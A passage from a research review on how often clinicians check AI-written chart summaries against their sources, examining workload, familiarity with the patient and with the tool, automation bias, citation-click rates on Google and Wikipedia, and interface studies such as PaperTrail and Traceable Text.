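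Missing reasons can have the same effect. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* analyses online discussions among clinicians, including one started by a rehabilitation clinician who had received an AI-written discharge summary. The summary listed the patient's new drugs but didn't explain an unusual combination of painkillers or the dose of an anticonvulsant, or say whether the patient had had a seizure. A link to the medication list would only have confirmed the doses, which the clinician already had. Readers who know less about the drugs might not have noticed the omissions. Kahl and colleagues likewise conclude that missing information is harder to detect than invented information.

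Clinicians notice doses and drug names. Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, watched 12 clinicians use a language model while working through two complex hospital cases. One involved choosing an antibiotic for a lung transplant patient with a severe penicillin allergy. The model gave clinical advice rather than chart summaries, but the reading habits are relevant. In 70% of encounters, clinicians scanned the answer for particular items instead of reading it in full. One said, "I'm skimming until I see the number or the drug name I care about". Another submitted a detailed prompt, scrolled quickly through the answer, paused at a table of doses and went straight back to the case.

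Clinicians can pay this kind of attention without checking a statement against its source. Several of these clinicians already had a plan and were looking for confirmation, and they stopped reading once they found it. A doctor who does this with a chart summary will read the dose carefully, see that it matches her expectation and have no reason to open the source. She might catch a dose that is ten times too high, but she probably won't notice if the summary gives the patient's previous dose, particularly if it's a common one.

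Some direct evidence suggests that physicians look more closely at surprising AI output. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* reports a simulation in which intensive care physicians received treatment recommendations from an AI system. Their eyes settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times in scenarios with unsafe advice, compared with 704 times in safe ones. Almost all of the difference came from looks at the recommendation rather than the explanations beside it, although the study was too small to rule out a modest difference in how often they looked at the explanations. However, a doctor who doubts a statement may find the patient's source note more useful than an explanation of the algorithm.

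Clinicians may also focus on checking the parts they know a tool tends to get wrong, though with a new tool they wouldn't yet know which parts those are. Nearly all the GPs in *Ambient scribe in general practice* said the software summarised the physical examination incorrectly, so they typed that section themselves. Several said it occasionally left out essential information or risk factors.

There is even less evidence on dates. Verma and colleagues asked physicians whether each patient had had a heart scan within the previous six months, which required finding a date. Their main results don't include how often the physicians consulted the record for that answer. Clinicians might rarely check dates because most look equally believable, but this is a guess.

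Software could flag suspect sentences for the reader to check. *CARE* (2026) tested this with three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, who could see both the source and the summary. They edited about half of the flagged sentences and a similar share of the unflagged ones. One clinician rewrote most summaries from scratch and so relied less on the flags. Edits are only a rough measure of checking, because a clinician can check a sentence and leave it unchanged. The study also didn't log whether clinicians accepted or rejected the flags, and it had too few participants to show whether flags would change what an ordinary reader checks.

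### How a plausible error escapes

A clinician who checks only surprising statements will open the source of an error only if the error looks surprising. Suppose a patient with heart failure arrives in hospital weighing 84 kg, and the summary gives the dry weight as 82 kg. The linked discharge note from January lists 82 kg on admission and 78 kg after treatment, so the summary should have given 78 kg. The same summary correctly says that the patient has cardiac sarcoidosis, a rare inflammatory disease of the heart.

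The sarcoidosis surprises the doctor, so she opens the link and finds a specialist's letter confirming it. She doesn't check the dry weight, because 82 kg is believable for someone who now weighs 84 kg. She therefore plans to remove about 2 kg of fluid when the patient has about 6 kg to lose. Opening the link for the dry weight would have shown her the mistake. Confirming the sarcoidosis may even make her trust the rest of the summary more.

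The doctor knows that dry weight matters, so her rule of checking important statements could have prevented her mistake. But a heart-failure summary contains many important statements, and dry weight was among the statements that physicians in the pilot most often accepted without opening the record.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the kind of error. Let *q* be the share of errors that look odd to a reader. Suppose the reader checks odd-looking statements at a rate of *a* and ordinary-looking ones at a rate of *b*. Then:

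share of errors checked = *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*

In a hypothetical example, a reader checks half of the odd-looking statements and 2% of the rest. If 80% of errors look odd, she will check about 40% of the errors. If only 20% look odd, she will check about 12% with the same habits. No study of chart summaries has measured these rates. Better models might make fewer obvious mistakes, which would reduce the total number of errors but leave a higher proportion that look ordinary.

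Selective checking can still be sensible. A clinician with time to check two statements will usually do better checking an unexpected diagnosis and a dangerous drug than two statements picked at random. But selective checking is less likely to catch errors that fit the clinician's expectations.

### Do observed sessions overstate everyday checking?

Clinicians probably do open source links when researchers watch, mainly because the researchers gave them reasons to check. In the click-to-inspect sessions, the feature under test was a tool for checking, and a moderator asked participants to explain their choices, so anyone who ignored the links would have had little to say. Researchers using the Scout protocol explicitly asked participants to verify. Even in the heart-failure pilot, physicians had to note their source after every question, which could have reminded them that they hadn't opened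 the record.

Small changes in a task can alter how carefully clinicians read. Rahdari and colleagues asked five of their participants to write a note to a specialist and use it as the prompt. These participants then engaged more critically with the answer and looked at whether the model had understood the main problem. *Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help*, an earlier eye-tracking study of people reading electrocardiograms, found a similar effect. Participants who verified their diagnoses with a checklist looked at more places on the tracing and corrected more errors than those who were only told to think analytically. The benefit was small, and it took about 30 extra seconds per tracing. Clinicians in a busy clinic aren't asked to check in these ways and often don't have the extra time.

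Study participants also had fewer interruptions, had set aside time for the session, and had no patient waiting for them to finish reading. In a survey or interview, clinicians may say they check more than they do, since few would want to tell a researcher that they skip checking.

Clinicians may also check more in practice than they did in these studies. The patients in the click-to-inspect study were invented, so a mistake could not harm anyone, whereas a doctor about to prescribe a blood thinner has a strong reason to make sure. Participants in the Scout trial timed themselves with a stopwatch, which may have encouraged them to hurry. The heart-failure physicians had no links to click, so they had to search the record for each check, and they might have checked more if one click had opened the right passage.

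Clinicians in real care also return to the chart several times. Verma and colleagues point out that they may review it before admission, while writing notes and again before ward rounds. They could catch an error during a later review that they missed on the first reading, even if nobody opens the link. Researchers who watch a session for only half an hour would not see this.

These arguments are reasonable, but direct instructions and questions seem likely to have a stronger effect, at least on the number of links that clinicians open. The argument that clinicians check more in real care is most convincing for high-risk decisions, where they know a mistake could hurt someone, and weaker for a routine summary before a follow-up visit.

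Duke may be well placed to test whether real responsibility leads clinicians to check more, because it has both trial participants and everyday users on the same tool. If Scout's logs record when someone opens an evidence card, researchers could compare how often the same people opened cards during the trial and in their own clinics for similar tasks. A higher rate in the clinics would support this idea. The comparison should separate patients by risk, since a single average could hide frequent checks before dangerous prescriptions and almost none before routine visits.

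## Does checking fall with workload, and with familiarity with the patient or the tool?

No published study seems to have compared how often clinicians open source links by workload, by patient familiarity (how well the clinician already knows the patient) or by tool familiarity (how long and how often the clinician has used the AI tool). All three could give a doctor reason to leave a link closed, because she may be short of time, know most of the patient's history already, or have rarely caught the tool in a mistake. The evidence on workload and tool familiarity is indirect and comes from research on alerts and AI-drafted notes, and from experiments. There is no evidence on patient familiarity.

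A heavy workload, familiarity with the patient and familiarity with the tool often, but not always, occur together, so they are easy to confuse. A resident on a night shift may be just as rushed as the clinic doctor but has never met the patient and may have started using the tool last week.

### Three reasons to skip a check

A simple way to separate the three is to weigh the cost of a check against its likely benefit. Let *p* be the chance, in the doctor's own estimate, that a statement is wrong. Let *b* be the time she would give up to avoid acting on that mistake, and *c* the cost of the check to her. She opens the link if:

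*p* × *b* > *c*

As an invented example, suppose a clinician would give up 30 minutes (1,800 seconds) to avoid a particular mistake, and a check takes 20 seconds. In a full clinic, each second is worth twice as much to her, so spending 20 seconds on the check is like spending 40 seconds when she is less busy.

| Situation | Chance she gives to an error | Expected benefit | Cost | Opens the link? |
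|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet clinic, new patient, new tool | 2% | 36 seconds | 20 seconds | Yes |
| Full clinic | 2% | 36 seconds | 40 seconds | No |
| She remembers the event herself | 0.1% | 1.8 seconds | 20 seconds | No |
| She has used the tool for months and noticed few errors | 1% | 18 seconds | 20 seconds | No |

A busy doctor has less time to check AI summaries, so she probably checks less. But she might not cut back on opening links as much as on checking overall. When she's busy, she might click the link to a cardiology note instead of searching the chart for it, because clicking is faster.

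A doctor who knows the patient can compare each statement in the summary with what she remembers. She has little reason to check a statement that matches her memory, and she may correct one that conflicts with it without opening the source. A doctor who doesn't know the patient has to rely on the source, so she needs the link more, but she may not realise this because she knows less that would make her suspicious of an error.

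Familiarity with the tool can raise or lower a clinician's trust in its output overall. Months without noticing an error should make her check less, while one serious mistake could make her check more. She may also learn that the tool handles scans well but confuses doses, and check only the doses.

### Workload

The most relevant log study is *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017). It covered 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines and cancer screening, that record systems showed to 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York between January 2010 and June 2013. A reminder counted as accepted if the clinician clicked "accept" or opened the set of orders it suggested.

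Clinicians' workload, measured in visits per year, had no detectable effect on the share of reminders they accepted. But the likelihood of acceptance fell by 30% with each additional reminder per visit, and by 10% with every five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats, meaning reminders that the clinician had already received for the same patient that year. Repeats made up about a quarter of the reminders that a typical clinician received.

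Visits per year are a crude measure of workload, because a part-time doctor with packed clinics would count as having a light one. The study compared clinicians with one another, so it can't show whether the same doctor accepts fewer reminders on a busy afternoon than on a quiet one.

Part of the 30% fall could also be arithmetic. If a clinician accepts one reminder at every visit, her acceptance rate is a third when she receives three reminders and a quarter when she receives four. The rate falls by 25% even though she accepts as many reminders as before. Likewise, if a reader always opens one link per summary, doubling the number of links halves the opening rate per link.

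Source links differ from reminders in ways that limit the comparison. A reminder interrupts the clinician, who must respond to or dismiss it, but a link sits in the text and can be ignored without doing anything. Ancker and colleagues would also have counted a reminder as not accepted when a clinician read it carefully and rejected it for good reason. The nearest equivalent to acceptance for a link is opening the source, which doesn't commit the clinician to any action.

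The finding about repeats probably applies best to source links. Ancker and colleagues chose repeats as a stand-in for alerts that contain little new information. A link to a note that confirms the summary is similar, since a clinician who opens it spends time and learns nothing new. After 20 such links in a row, she may well stop opening them, even if the twenty-first would have exposed an error.

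Interviews with hospital staff suggest that timing matters too. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians named time pressure and information overload among the causes of fatigue. They reported quickly dismissing alerts that appeared as they opened a chart, because they had opened it for another reason. Some chart summaries also appear at that moment. A clinician who wants one blood result may skip the whole summary because of her workload, and so never decide whether to check its sources.

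Experiments on automation bias test time pressure more directly. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked without AI, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI estimate beside each image. In both rounds, they judged half the images under a time limit.

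Wrong AI advice overturned a correct first estimate at a rate of about 7%, and time pressure didn't raise that rate. It did make the resulting errors larger. To see how much the experts leaned on the AI, Rosbach and colleagues modelled each final estimate roughly as a weighted average:

final estimate = *w*₁ × own first estimate + *w*₂ × AI estimate

Experts gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own. With equal weights, an expert who first said 30% and then saw an AI estimate of 50% would settle on 40%. Under time pressure, experts moved further towards the AI's estimate, whether or not it was right, although their own still counted slightly more.

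These experts always had the evidence, an image, on the screen in front of them. A clinician reading a chart summary has to click to see the evidence, so time pressure might affect her more. On the other hand, the experts were estimating a quantity by eye, where it can be reasonable to settle on a value between one's own estimate and a second opinion, which a doctor can't do when the choice is between "stopped" and "restarted".

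Other experiments have found conflicting effects of pressure. Rosbach and colleagues cite Rice and colleagues (2008), who found that people relied more on automation when time was short, and Rieger and Manzey (2022), who found that they relied on it less. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, 120 medical students prescribed drugs in a simulated system whose safety alerts were sometimes wrong. With wrong alerts, students missed 33.3% more prescribing errors than with no alerts in simple scenarios, 24.5% more in simple scenarios with interruptions and 26.7% more in complex ones. Interruptions and complexity evidently didn't make the students more dependent on the alerts. Even in the easiest condition, many didn't look for errors that the system hadn't flagged.

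The evidence on workload is therefore indirect and mixed. Time pressure seems to increase reliance on AI in some tasks, but clinicians' workload over a year didn't predict how they responded to reminders. Many hospitals already hold data that could test the question. If a tool logs link openings, analysts could compare each clinician's opening rate per summary on days with 10 appointments and days with 20.

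### Familiarity with the patient

No study here compares checking by clinicians who know the patient with checking by those who don't. The argument that familiarity affects checking rests on a contrast Parambath and colleagues draw between a clinician who has just treated the patient and one who is first learning about the patient from the summary.

In the apixaban example, the doctor who restarted the drug in April would probably object to a summary saying only that the patient had stopped taking it. A locum (a doctor filling in for an absent colleague) would see nothing strange in it, and could discover the problem only by opening the note and reading past the highlighted line.

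A doctor's memory of a patient can also be incomplete. A family doctor may know her patient's diabetes thoroughly but not know that a kidney specialist changed a drug dose last week. If the summary gives the old dose, her familiarity makes the error harder to catch, because the dose matches what she remembers and she takes the match as confirmation.

For this reason, opening rates can't show which group is safer. Suppose two doctors each read summaries containing ten errors. The first knows the patients, recognises five errors from memory and finds one more by opening a link. The second has never met the patients, opens twice as many links and finds two errors. A hospital looking only at click data would conclude that the second doctor was the more careful reader, although she missed eight errors and the first missed four.

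We can't tell from existing studies how large these effects are. The Scout trial at Duke excluded participants who knew the patients. This made its comparison between methods fairer, but it meant the trial couldn't compare participants who knew the patients with those who didn't. Most research on AI-drafted visit notes can't make that comparison either, because the clinician has just seen the patient.

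Ancker and colleagues' data faintly suggest that familiarity with the patient may play a role. Clinicians who received more repeated reminders accepted fewer of them, and a repeated reminder always concerns a patient whose chart the clinician has opened before. Some clinicians may have ignored reminders because they already knew, for example, that the patient had refused the vaccine. But the study didn't separate the effect of knowing the patient from annoyance at seeing the same message again.

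Researchers could use the audit log to measure how familiar a clinician is with each patient. They could then compare how often she opens links for patients whose charts she has opened ten times and for patients new to her. They would also need reviewers to check the summaries for errors, as the two-doctor example shows.

### Familiarity with the tool: the Romanian survey

The fullest survey evidence comes from a hospital in Timișoara, western Romania. For *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) invited 315 doctors, nurses and public health specialists to take part between January and March 2026, and analysed 126 responses. Of these respondents, 56 had used generative AI for clinical documents at least weekly over the previous three months. Just over half of the 56 were residents, and nine in ten used ChatGPT. They most often used AI for referral or discharge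 letters and discharge summaries.

These regular users said they checked an average of 70.3% of outputs line by line before adding them to the record (95% confidence interval 65.6% to 75.0%). Thirty-six of them (64.3%) had come across at least one clinically relevant error. The questionnaire defined this as an error that could have affected the patient's diagnosis, treatment, follow-up or safety if it had entered the record uncorrected.

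Users who trusted the accuracy of AI output more reported checking less. Spearman's ρ, which measures how closely two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1, was −0.31 (p = 0.020). Squaring this gives about 0.10, so trust accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation in how users ranked on checking. The average trust score was 44.4 out of 100, and 73.2% of users said they were concerned about factual errors.

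Users who had come across a clinically relevant error reported checking 74.1% of outputs, compared with 63.5% among those who hadn't. Seeing an error may have made them more careful, or they may have found errors because they were already careful. Suppose that 2% of an AI tool's statements are wrong. Someone who checks 10 statements has an 82% chance of finding no error (0.98¹⁰), while someone who checks 50 has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰).

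The same process could explain the link between trust and checking. A clinician who checks little finds few errors, concludes that the tool is reliable and sees even less reason to check. Stoiacovici and colleagues acknowledge that their survey can't show whether trust reduces checking or checking less increases trust. Users didn't check 30% of outputs line by line, but Stoiacovici and colleagues suggest that experienced users may concentrate on the tasks and passages they consider prone to error.

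The 70.3% is an average of people's own guesses and shouldn't be read as an estimate of how often clinicians open source links. Most of the drafts came from ChatGPT and had no links to the chart. Users probably typed or pasted in much of the information themselves, so they could compare a draft with what they had just entered. "Line by line" also doesn't specify a comparison with the record, so a clinician who reread every sentence to see whether it made sense could truthfully have answered 100%.

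The respondents, like the physicians who reviewed adherence reports, were responsible for the finished documents, so they probably checked more than someone reading a summary for background would.

The survey measures trust, which is related to familiarity with the tool but not the same. For example, a new user can trust a tool because a colleague recommended it. Stoiacovici and colleagues asked about weekly hours of AI use, working hours and time spent on documentation, but they don't report how any of these related to checking. They surveyed each clinician only once, so their data can't show whether individual clinicians checked less over time.

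### Does editing fall over time?

AI scribes draft a visit note from a recorded conversation. The software keeps its draft, so researchers can measure how much of it a clinician changed before signing, and can follow the same clinician over time. Editing is an imperfect sign of checking, but the measure comes from records of what clinicians did.

*AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026), a working paper, has the longest follow-up. It covers 1,868 physicians in a large American health network who received access to a scribe called Abridge at different times between May 2024 and November 2025. Two of its results about editing are hard to reconcile with each other.

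In simple monthly averages, physicians left 80% to 90% of the AI's text unedited from the start, and this share stayed roughly stable. In a second analysis, the share was 4.0 percentage points higher after two to five months of access than in each physician's first month, and 10.8 points higher after six to twelve months. Aslim and colleagues interpret this increase as growing reliance on the tool.

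The second result probably doesn't simply measure a fall in editing. For primary care physicians, acceptance rose by an estimated 30.5 points after six to twelve months. But the monthly averages for the same group start at about 80% to 85%, so a 30-point rise would take them above 100%. One possible reason is that the analysis includes months before physicians had the tool, when the data show acceptance as zero. It has the same number of observations (27,639) as another analysis in the paper that does include those months. If the zeros are part of the baseline, the rise partly reflects physicians starting to use the scribe. It is safer to rely on the monthly averages, which are stable and give little sign that editing fell.

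Even a real fall wouldn't prove that physicians were checking less, because the drafts may have improved. The number of corrections depends on two things:

corrections = errors in the draft × share of errors the clinician catches

A physician may correct fewer errors over time because she checks less carefully or because the drafts improve. Suppose she corrects eight of ten errors in early drafts and four errors a year later. If the later drafts contain five errors, she still catches 80%, but if they contain ten, she catches only 40%. The editing record is the same in both cases, so researchers would need an independent count of the errors in the drafts or in the signed notes to tell them apart.

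Better drafts are a realistic explanation. Abridge releases new versions of its models after clinicians have compared them with the current one in blinded tests, though the models don't learn automatically from physicians' edits. Physicians may also have learned to say more of their findings aloud, which would give the software more information. Aslim and colleagues found that recordings grew longer with experience. They list this kind of learning as one possible explanation, along with changes in the types of visit physicians used the scribe for.

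Abridge also has a feature similar to a source link. A physician can highlight any part of the note to see the matching passage of the transcript, which this network keeps for 30 days. The researchers had daily platform data on physicians' use of the scribe, but they don't report how often anyone used this feature. If the platform records that, the researchers could use the same data to test whether clinicians consult the source less as they gain experience.

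Like the monthly averages, editing time gives no clear sign of less care. Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, studied Abridge in 14 emergency departments and compared clinicians' AI-drafted notes with their own ordinary notes. Among 164 clinicians, the median editing time was 19.2 minutes for AI notes and 18.4 minutes for the others, and the difference within clinicians was close to zero. Clinicians typed 722 fewer characters per AI note, so some of the time may have gone into reading the draft. Kashiouris and colleagues followed use of the tool into early 2026, when about three quarters of active users relied on it for more than 40% of their notes. They didn't track editing time over that period or check the notes for accuracy.

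Clinicians also edit for reasons unrelated to errors. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, reviewers examined notes from 200 visits and found that edits mostly concerned clinical facts. Changes to orders were the most common (40.0%), followed by symptoms (30.3%) and prescriptions (27.3%), while only 7.2% concerned language style. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) puts more emphasis on deleting and reorganising text. If much of the editing is shortening, a clinician who edits less may simply have stopped trimming long notes.

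The second of these studies also found that clinicians differed widely in how much they edited, and that a small group changed very little. It suggests workflow pressure and familiarity with the system as possible causes, but did not test either. The clinicians who changed very little could have been careless, or they could have received better drafts because their visits were simpler.

There is even less evidence on AI-drafted replies to patients. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians at a hospital working in a language other than English started from the draft in 58% of cases. When they kept more than a tenth of a draft, about 86% of it remained in the final message. They spent less time writing, but spent longer reading, which cancelled out the saving. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that use of drafts was low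 in real-world pilots and that nearly all drafts needed editing before being sent. These results don't show whether the same clinicians edited less after several months.

*Editing with AI* (2025) found that when doctors could directly edit AI answers to patients' questions, they changed only 34 of 144. One doctor explained leaving an answer alone because it was "not completely wrong". The paper warns that doctors may gradually adopt the AI's wording and judgement as their own. If so, a low editing rate could reflect a lower standard for what needs correcting, even among doctors who still read every line.

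Studies of alerts disagree about whether clinicians respond less over time. Ancker and colleagues tracked six newly introduced reminders among 46 clinicians and found no steady decline in acceptance. An earlier study they cite found that responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. The New York clinics in Ancker's study had used their record system since 2003, so many clinicians may have grown used to reminders well before the new ones appeared. Clinicians would be less familiar with a first AI summary tool, so their habits might change more.

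The evidence on tool familiarity is indirect and doesn't establish that checking falls with experience. A decline is plausible, especially for a tool that makes few noticeable errors, and the Romanian survey is consistent with this. To detect a decline, researchers would need to track how often the same clinicians open links, starting in their first month with the tool, and measure the quality of the summaries over the same period. They would also have to account for patient familiarity, because a family doctor who has used a tool for a year has also seen many of the same patients again.

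## Do people open the citations in search engines, chatbots and reference works?

Large studies have found that people rarely open citations on the web. Google users clicked a link in an AI summary in about 1% of visits to pages with a summary. Wikipedia readers clicked a reference in about 0.3% of page views. The two rates measure different things, so they don't show which readers check more, and neither predicts what a doctor will do with a chart summary. But the studies do give some idea of why people click.

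### Google's AI summaries

The Google figure comes from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). The study followed 900 American adults who had installed an app that tracked their browsing. Pew obtained the web addresses they visited in March 2025, then repeated their Google searches in April to see what the results pages contained. Of 68,879 unique searches, 12,593 (18%) produced an AI summary. The median summary was 67 words long, and 88% cited at least three sources.

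Pew found that when a results page had an AI summary, users clicked one of the summary's cited sources in 1% of visits and an ordinary search result in 8%. When there was no summary, they clicked an ordinary result in 15% of visits. Users were also more likely to stop browsing altogether after a page with a summary (26% of visits) than after one without (16%).

Pew's 1% is a rate per visit, so the closest hospital equivalent is the share of summaries in which a clinician opens a link. The rate per link must be lower, because Pew counted only the next action, so each visit could produce at most one click. If a summary has three links, 1% per visit is about 0.3% per link.

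Pew could have missed some clicks because it checked only the first three sources in each summary, so a click on the fourth would have counted as leaving Google for another site. Some summaries may also have cited different sources in April than in March. But when the same link appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results, Pew credited the click to the summary. Even if the true rate were three times as high, users would still have opened no sources in 97% of visits.

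The drop from 15% to 8% is harder to interpret, because people who see AI summaries tend to have asked different questions from people who don't. Only 8% of one- or two-word searches produced a summary, compared with 53% of searches with ten or more words. Someone who types the name of a shop probably wants to visit its website, whereas someone who asks how long to boil an egg wants a number and may stop once they have read it. A doctor who checks a chart summary for the date of a patient's last heart scan may stop there for the same reason.

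### References on Wikipedia

Piccardi, Redi and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia*, recorded how readers of the English edition used references over four weeks in March and April 2019. They removed editors and automated visitors from the data. Their main measure was:

click-through rate = page views with at least one reference click ÷ all page views

The Wikipedia study included only pages with at least one clickable reference, and counted repeated views of a page in the same browser tab as one. Readers clicked a reference in 0.29% of page views overall, 0.56% on desktop computers and 0.13% on mobile devices. Wikipedia cited 24 million distinct web addresses at the time, and readers clicked only 7% of them during the month.

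Although the click rate per page view was low, the same research recorded more than 14 million reference clicks in one month, according to *Navigating Knowledge* (2025), a review of research on Wikipedia's readers. The site had more than 35 million reference links, or about nine for each of the 3.9 million articles with citations. If a typical page view displayed nine links, a click rate of 0.29% per view would be about 0.03% per link. The true rate per link is probably lower, because popular articles tend to be longer and have more references.

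The click rate also depends on how researchers average it. The 0.29% pools all page views, so popular articles count for more. When Piccardi and colleagues gave every article equal weight, the average rose to 1.1% on desktop and 0.52% on mobile, because a rarely viewed page can have a very high rate by chance, such as 10% from one click in ten views. A hospital that averaged its clinicians' individual rates would have the same problem with clinicians who had seen only a few summaries.

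Readers with a mouse could also hover over a footnote number to see a small box describing the source. They kept the box open for more than a second in 1.4% of page views, compared with 0.56% for clicks on desktop. The box typically lists the title, author, year and publisher, so readers can judge whether the source looks respectable but not whether it supports the sentence.

Few readers took even the first step towards a source. On desktop, though, clicking a footnote number takes the reader to the reference list, and 34% of those clicks led straight to a click on a reference. Hovering was a weaker sign of interest, as only 6.5% of hovers led directly to a footnote click.

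### Are these readers checking anything?

Many Wikipedia readers who click a reference seem to want more information. Piccardi and colleagues matched short articles with long ones of similar topic and popularity, and found click-through rates of 0.68% for the short ones and 0.27% for the long ones. Lower-quality articles also drew more clicks than better ones of similar length.

Piccardi and colleagues compared earlier and later versions of 120,000 articles that had grown over about six months without much change in popularity, because short articles might simply attract more curious readers. Readers clicked references less often in the longer versions, and the difference became statistically significant once an article had grown by 17%. The researchers concluded that people use references mainly when the article doesn't contain what they are looking for.

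The references readers chose fit this explanation. Readers were more likely to click when the sentence or the reference concerned a birth, death, marriage or family relationship, or when the source was recent. They clicked less often on references about awards and career debuts. On scientific pages, they favoured sources that were free to read. A reader who opens an obituary may be checking the date of death, but may just as well want to read about the person's life.

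Clinicians may use source links in the same way. If a summary mentions a scan but leaves out the measurements, a doctor who needs them will open the report. If a later version of the software includes the measurements, the doctor has less reason to open it, even if the measurements are wrong. A hospital's clinicians could therefore open fewer links because the summaries had become more complete. The hospital couldn't tell from the clicks alone whether clinicians had also become less careful.

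### A chatbot with more detailed evidence

People might check the evidence more if it were displayed more clearly. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 26 scientists and engineers at NASA. Participants could ask a chatbot questions about four research papers on Mars exploration, which they didn't know well. With the ordinary interface, they could click a highlighted sentence in an answer to see the exact source text.

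PaperTrail divided each answer into separate claims and matched them with claims in the papers. It marked evidence in the answer that had no good match. It also listed relevant claims the answer had left out, which ordinary source links can't do. A coloured bar showed how many of the relevant claims the answer included.

Each participant completed two tasks, one with each interface. In one task, they edited an AI-written draft of about 300 words comparing the four papers. In the other, they edited an AI-written defence of one paper as though it were their own and they expected criticism from reviewers. The researchers suggested spending about 20 minutes on each. They used the amount of editing to measure how far participants relied on the AI:

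reliance = 1 − (number of word changes ÷ number of words in the longer version)

The count left out common words such as "the". If the draft and the final version each had 200 counted words and the participant had replaced 50, the score would be 0.75. A participant who changed nothing would score 1.

| Average result | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | .015 |
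| Reliance on the draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | .313 |
| Confidence in the edited text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | .525 |
| Usability score | 5.05 | 4.48 | .026 |
| Clicks on source features | 8.26 | 12.47 | .137 |

Participants trusted the model less after using PaperTrail, but they did not make more edits to the draft. Those who trusted the model more tended to edit less when they had ordinary citations, but not when they used PaperTrail.

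Martin-Boyle and colleagues attribute the lack of change partly to time pressure, slow responses and a complicated interface. More than half of the participants mentioned the time limit, and one said it had made them depend on the AI more and check less. PaperTrail took around 90 seconds to answer a question. One participant found the display cluttered on a small laptop, and its panels sometimes showed only a line or two of text. The researchers also suggest that some people left the draft alone because they expected PaperTrail to warn them of any problems.

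We can't tell from the number of clicks whether participants checked more. Martin-Boyle and colleagues call the increase "marginally significant", but its *p* value of .137 is well above their own threshold of .05. The number of clicks also varied enormously between participants. The researchers acknowledge that extra clicks could come from careful checking or from confusion about an unfamiliar interface. The paper reports total clicks per task but not how many claims or links each person saw, so we can't calculate opening rates.

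The editing score is an imperfect measure of checking, as it is for AI scribes. One participant reported making no edits but had asked the chatbot questions to verify its answers. The researchers didn't assess the quality of the final texts, so the study doesn't show whether participants removed the errors that mattered. With only 26 people, it could also have missed a modest difference in editing.

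Martin-Boyle and colleagues excluded another 12 people who finished the study because they rushed through without using the interface, typed nonsense, or had delays that kept them from engaging with the information. Excluding them is reasonable in a comparison of two displays, but the average number of clicks then leaves out some of the people who ignored the evidence. A hospital that wants to know how often its clinicians open links would have to count such people.

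A hospital can remove some of the obstacles by buying a faster tool with a simpler screen, but it can't easily give a doctor another 20 minutes with each chart. Judging by PaperTrail, clinicians could therefore become more sceptical of an AI chart summary and still leave its text unchanged.

### Phrase-level links beside a medical note

Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) had much better results in *Traceable Text* with a simpler display and a narrower task. They put an AI summary next to the medical note it came from. When a reader hovered over a phrase in either one, the matching text in the other lit up.

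The researchers recruited 21 non-clinicians, 16 of them from a hospital's patient and family advisory council, and analysed the results of the 20 who finished. Among those who gave their age, the median was 60. The participants read real progress notes about patients with heart disease, with summaries written by GPT-4.

Each person answered four multiple-choice questions, two with the links and two without, about summaries that contained real AI errors. An answer counted as correct only if the person selected every right option and no wrong one, which required noticing that the summary and note disagreed. According to one summary, for example, the doctor had requested tests for both cholesterol and blood pressure. The note called for new cholesterol values, but described the blood pressure as stable and needing no change.

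Participants answered 70% of these questions correctly with the links (28 of 40) and 12.5% without them (5 of 40). The links also cut their average time from 2.9 minutes to 1.8. When the summaries had no errors, participants answered 90% correctly with the links and 75% without them, a smaller difference that could have been due to chance.

Participants were about equally confident with and without the links, even though they gave far fewer correct answers without them. People who had missed the disagreement evidently didn't know it. This is a problem for any system that lets readers decide when to open a source, because participants' confidence gave them little guidance.

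The result shows that links can help people find errors when a question prompts them to look. Kambhamettu and colleagues don't report how many links participants opened, so we can't tell from the result how often people look without being asked. The closest evidence comes from the last part of the session, in which participants spent 5 to 10 minutes reading one of their own medical notes. Six read the summary first and used the links to look up details, and three of these hovered over every link. Five others started with the note and used the links to understand it. Two used links in both directions, largely to check whether the summary was right.

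Three people went through every link, which is a lot for so small a group. But they had just learned how the tool worked, a researcher was on the video call, and the note was about their own health. A clinician reading her twentieth summary of the day would have none of these reasons to explore the links.

The texts were also much shorter than a hospital record. A typical summary had about 150 words and its note about 300, so the two fitted side by side. Clinicians would need less help with medical language, but would often have to follow links into several long notes. Medical experts reviewed 159 of the study's links and judged 129 (81%) completely correct, 18 slightly off in meaning and 12 wrong.

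### Infobuttons: an older test with clinicians

Clinicians' record systems have for decades had a different kind of link, called an infobutton. It is a small icon next to a drug, diagnosis or test result that opens medical reference material on that subject. A doctor who clicks the icon next to apixaban, for example, might see its usual doses and side effects.

Clinicians don't often use infobuttons, which are links in electronic health records to reference material tailored to the patient or task. Cook, Teixeira and colleagues (2016) reviewed the research in *Context-sensitive decision support (infobuttons) in electronic health records* and found that clinicians with access used them an average of 0.3 to 7.4 times a month, or from about once every three months to about once every four days. Clinicians used infobuttons less than reference links that weren't tailored to the patient or task.

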